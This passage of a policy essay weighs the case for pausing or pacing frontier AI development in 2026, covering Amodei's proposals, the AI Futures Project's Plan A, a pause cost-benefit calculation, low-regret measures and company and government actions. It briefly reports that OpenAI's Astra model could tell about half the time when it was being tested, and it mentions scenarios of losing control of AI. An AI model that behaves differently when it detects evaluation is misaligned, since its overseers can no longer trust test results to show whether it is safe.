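Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives another argument against stopping too soon in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

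Someone with Erdil's dates could apply the same argument to 2026, since researchers will presumably learn even more from the models of 2030. But anyone who waits for the best moment has to recognise it and act before it passes. If AI research sped up sharply in the meantime, that moment might last only a few months, and one company might hold most of the evidence.

### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

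In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario about how to avoid the events of *AI 2027*. The group calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of" and stresses that it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

In the plan, two countries make a deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to check that neither is cheating, which Planned Obsolescence describes as arms control. Each country can then take time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Research doesn't stop for the whole period. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would keep moving slowly towards superintelligence, perhaps over a decade instead of a single year. *AI 2027's author returns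 with a plan to change the ending* adds that they would use the time to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

Life would still change enormously. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, and by the middle of the decade only 8% of Americans have paid work. A "Citizen's Dividend" distributes the wealth. This may not be very reassuring to people who worry about gradual disempowerment, because citizens who live on a dividend can't threaten to strike.

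Semafor's *View* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale, because world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. A commenter on the announcement objected that if American leaders came to believe superintelligence was this dangerous, they might simply take over the AI companies, which would be easier to explain to voters than a complicated deal with China.

Plan A's dates are now a problem too. It has presidential candidates arguing about AI during the 2028 campaign, which leaves some time before 2030, but four months after publishing it, the same team expected an SAR in 2027. By Mowshowitz's test, Plan A may need more time than the team thinks is left, so the team now wants companies to pause first. If the team is wrong about 2027, Plan A will become more practical again.

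### The cost of being wrong

A government can prepare for a short window or a long one, and can be right or wrong either way.

| | The window is short | The window is long |
|---|---|---|
| **Act as if it is short** | Emergency measures have a chance of preventing a loss of control | People get the benefits of new AI later, and may ignore the next warning |
| **Act as if it is long** | People may lose control before the main measures take effect | Research, laws and treaties have time to work |

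The bottom-left mistake is the worst, because people can't correct it afterwards. The top-right mistake could also do great harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is right, an unnecessary two-year delay would mean a great many preventable deaths. The harm would be smaller if people made better use of existing AI during the delay. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a halt to more powerful models wouldn't stop anyone from using the ones we have.

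How likely does a short window have to be before a pause is worthwhile? If *p* is the chance that the window is short, a pause is worth it when

p × (benefit if short) > (1 − p) × (cost if long)

Suppose we count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and an unnecessary pause as a loss of 2. Suppose also that if the window is short, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 30%, a benefit of 20. Pausing is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the window is short, is above about 9%. Erdil's estimate of a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years would be above that threshold.

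But if companies wasted the time and the risk fell only from 50% to 48%, the benefit would be 2, and *p* would have to be above 50%. So people who agree about the date can disagree about a pause because they expect companies to use it differently. The sum also leaves out the option of waiting. If a pause in a year would work just as well, which Kokotajlo and Christiano doubt, it would be better to wait and learn more.

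### Measures that are useful either way

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures worth taking even if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely. They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They would first like governments to define when automated research becomes too dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have to move people and money from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They say this shift would be impossible without preparation now.

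Their recommendations include more openness about automated research, a government that understands it better, and technology for checking whether other countries keep to an agreement. They want AI companies to publish more about what is driving progress, but would make disclosure compulsory only for matters related to managing risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models that only their staff use. A law like this would help solve the problem of an SAR that exists for months before the public hears about it.

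| Measure | If the window is short | If the window is long |
|---|---|---|
| Protect models from theft | Makes it safer to pause | Prevents theft for years |
| Report incidents with internal models | Gives governments some warning | Provides evidence for better laws |
| Develop ways to verify an agreement | Helps if they work in time | Makes a treaty much easier |
| Pause the whole industry now | Could prevent a catastrophe | Delays benefits and may use up public support |
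| Train a new generation of safety researchers | Mostly too late | Very valuable |

The first three measures are useful whatever the date, but they may not be enough if little time is left. A company could protect its models perfectly and report every incident on time and still build a system it can't control. People who expect a loss of control in 2027 therefore support these measures and also want a pause.

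The date can also change what counts as a good compromise. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, which would have made leading developers hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate. But it would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that AI safety advocates were divided. Some thought that the bill was worth accepting to start building federal oversight, and that waiting for a better one from a Democratic Congress would waste valuable time.

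Democrats then won sweeping victories in the November midterms, so waiting may yet produce a better law. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. A better bill is worth a seven-month wait to someone planning for 2040, but the wait uses up a large part of the time left for someone who expects an SAR in 2027.

### What companies have done since September

In August, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking. Rodriguez says outside testers later found the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In September, the company paused again, and this pause included training and testing of its most capable models.

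That month, Amodei proposed what he calls "pacing the frontier". He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, and governments to coordinate with China. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported the general idea. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake America.

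The companies kept releasing new models. By 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #195*. Pacing has so far had little visible effect on releases, though it was never meant to stop them altogether.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and limits on the general pace of progress. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

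Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the delay. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if security hasn't improved enough by January.

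Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a model every 90 days and made no progress during the wait, a 14-day wait would reduce its output from about 4 models a year to 3.5, and a 60- to 90-day wait would reduce it to between 2 and 2.4. In practice, older models would keep working during the wait, so the law would slow progress less than this.

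Six weeks is also much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while it tries to set a good example, and that even its standards are "woefully inadequate".

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit. Companies would agree not to build models above a certain level until researchers could understand and monitor them better. He suggested measuring the level partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* in The Straits Times.

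OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, even if it is perfectly aligned. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. It also says that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. These are good reasons for common rules, but perplexity alone would be a poor basis for them, because further training can make a model much better at long tasks while hardly changing its perplexity. OpenAI rightly wants to use other tests too.

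### Governments have mostly left it to the companies

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so the government can't force a company to keep its promises. America and China have also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

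Anthropic has promised six METR staff employee-like access to its premises and researchers. But Mother Jones points out that such access depends on company policy, unlike a bank examiner's. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that only a law can make every company comply.

Trump has opposed broad restrictions, partly because he fears losing ground to China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies' position with Boeing's before the 737 Max disaster, when pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. Molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for DNA research at the Asilomar conference in 1975, but they weren't competing for hundreds of billions of dollars.

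None of these measures commits a company to stopping before it builds an SAR. They may still be useful if an SAR is still a long way off, because evaluators, audits and a communication channel with Beijing take time to work well. Someone who expects an SAR in 2027 would consider them a start at best.

### The side effects of naming a year

A forecaster who names a year gets more attention but may lose credibility if the year passes without the predicted event. The AI Futures Project probably lost some credibility when it moved its dates back in 2025, though journalists still covered Plan A in July 2026. Moving the dates back again might be harder to explain, particularly if officials had acted on the first date.

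Critics have also said that *AI 2027* encouraged America to race China. The rivalry with DeepCent drives much of its plot, even in the better ending. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. When asked whether America could pause if AI were getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had answered part of this charge in advance. They wrote in a footnote to *AI 2027* that they were "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events wouldn't happen. The race also ends with nearly everyone dead, which gives readers a reason not to race. Still, readers may remember the rivalry more clearly than the warning. Vance's answer is weak evidence that the story caused his concern, because American officials were worried about China long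 before they read it. He also didn't dismiss the idea of a pause.

Someone who hears that catastrophe is coming next year may also decide that nothing can help. Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. Kokotajlo and Christiano would agree. There is little evidence of how often people give up. The best-known responses have been resignations, protests and campaigns, but people who quietly give up are much less likely to make the news.

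### Careers and savings

The AI safety researchers Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton resigned from Anthropic around the beginning of September. Coxon warned that companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, and later pledged to donate his equity. Benton said AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's published lectures, urges people persuaded by them to work on the problem full-time if they can, and otherwise to speak about it publicly.

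A short window favours work that can have an effect within months, such as security, testing or advising a legislator. A student who leaves a doctorate to do this work gives up less if the window is short. If it is long, the student might have done better research after finishing the doctorate, and may find it hard to go back.

Some people have also changed how they save. Nate Soares told The Atlantic's Matteo Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that he didn't put money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Soares has no firm date for superintelligence, so a person can make this choice without expecting disaster in 2027.

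For most people, even a fairly high risk of catastrophe is a weak reason to stop saving. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $4,300 in thirty years. With a 20% chance that the money will be useless by then, its expected value is still about $3,500. Someone who spends everything and survives could also have a very unpleasant old age. Mowshowitz makes the related point that people who say there is no time left would behave differently if they fully believed it.
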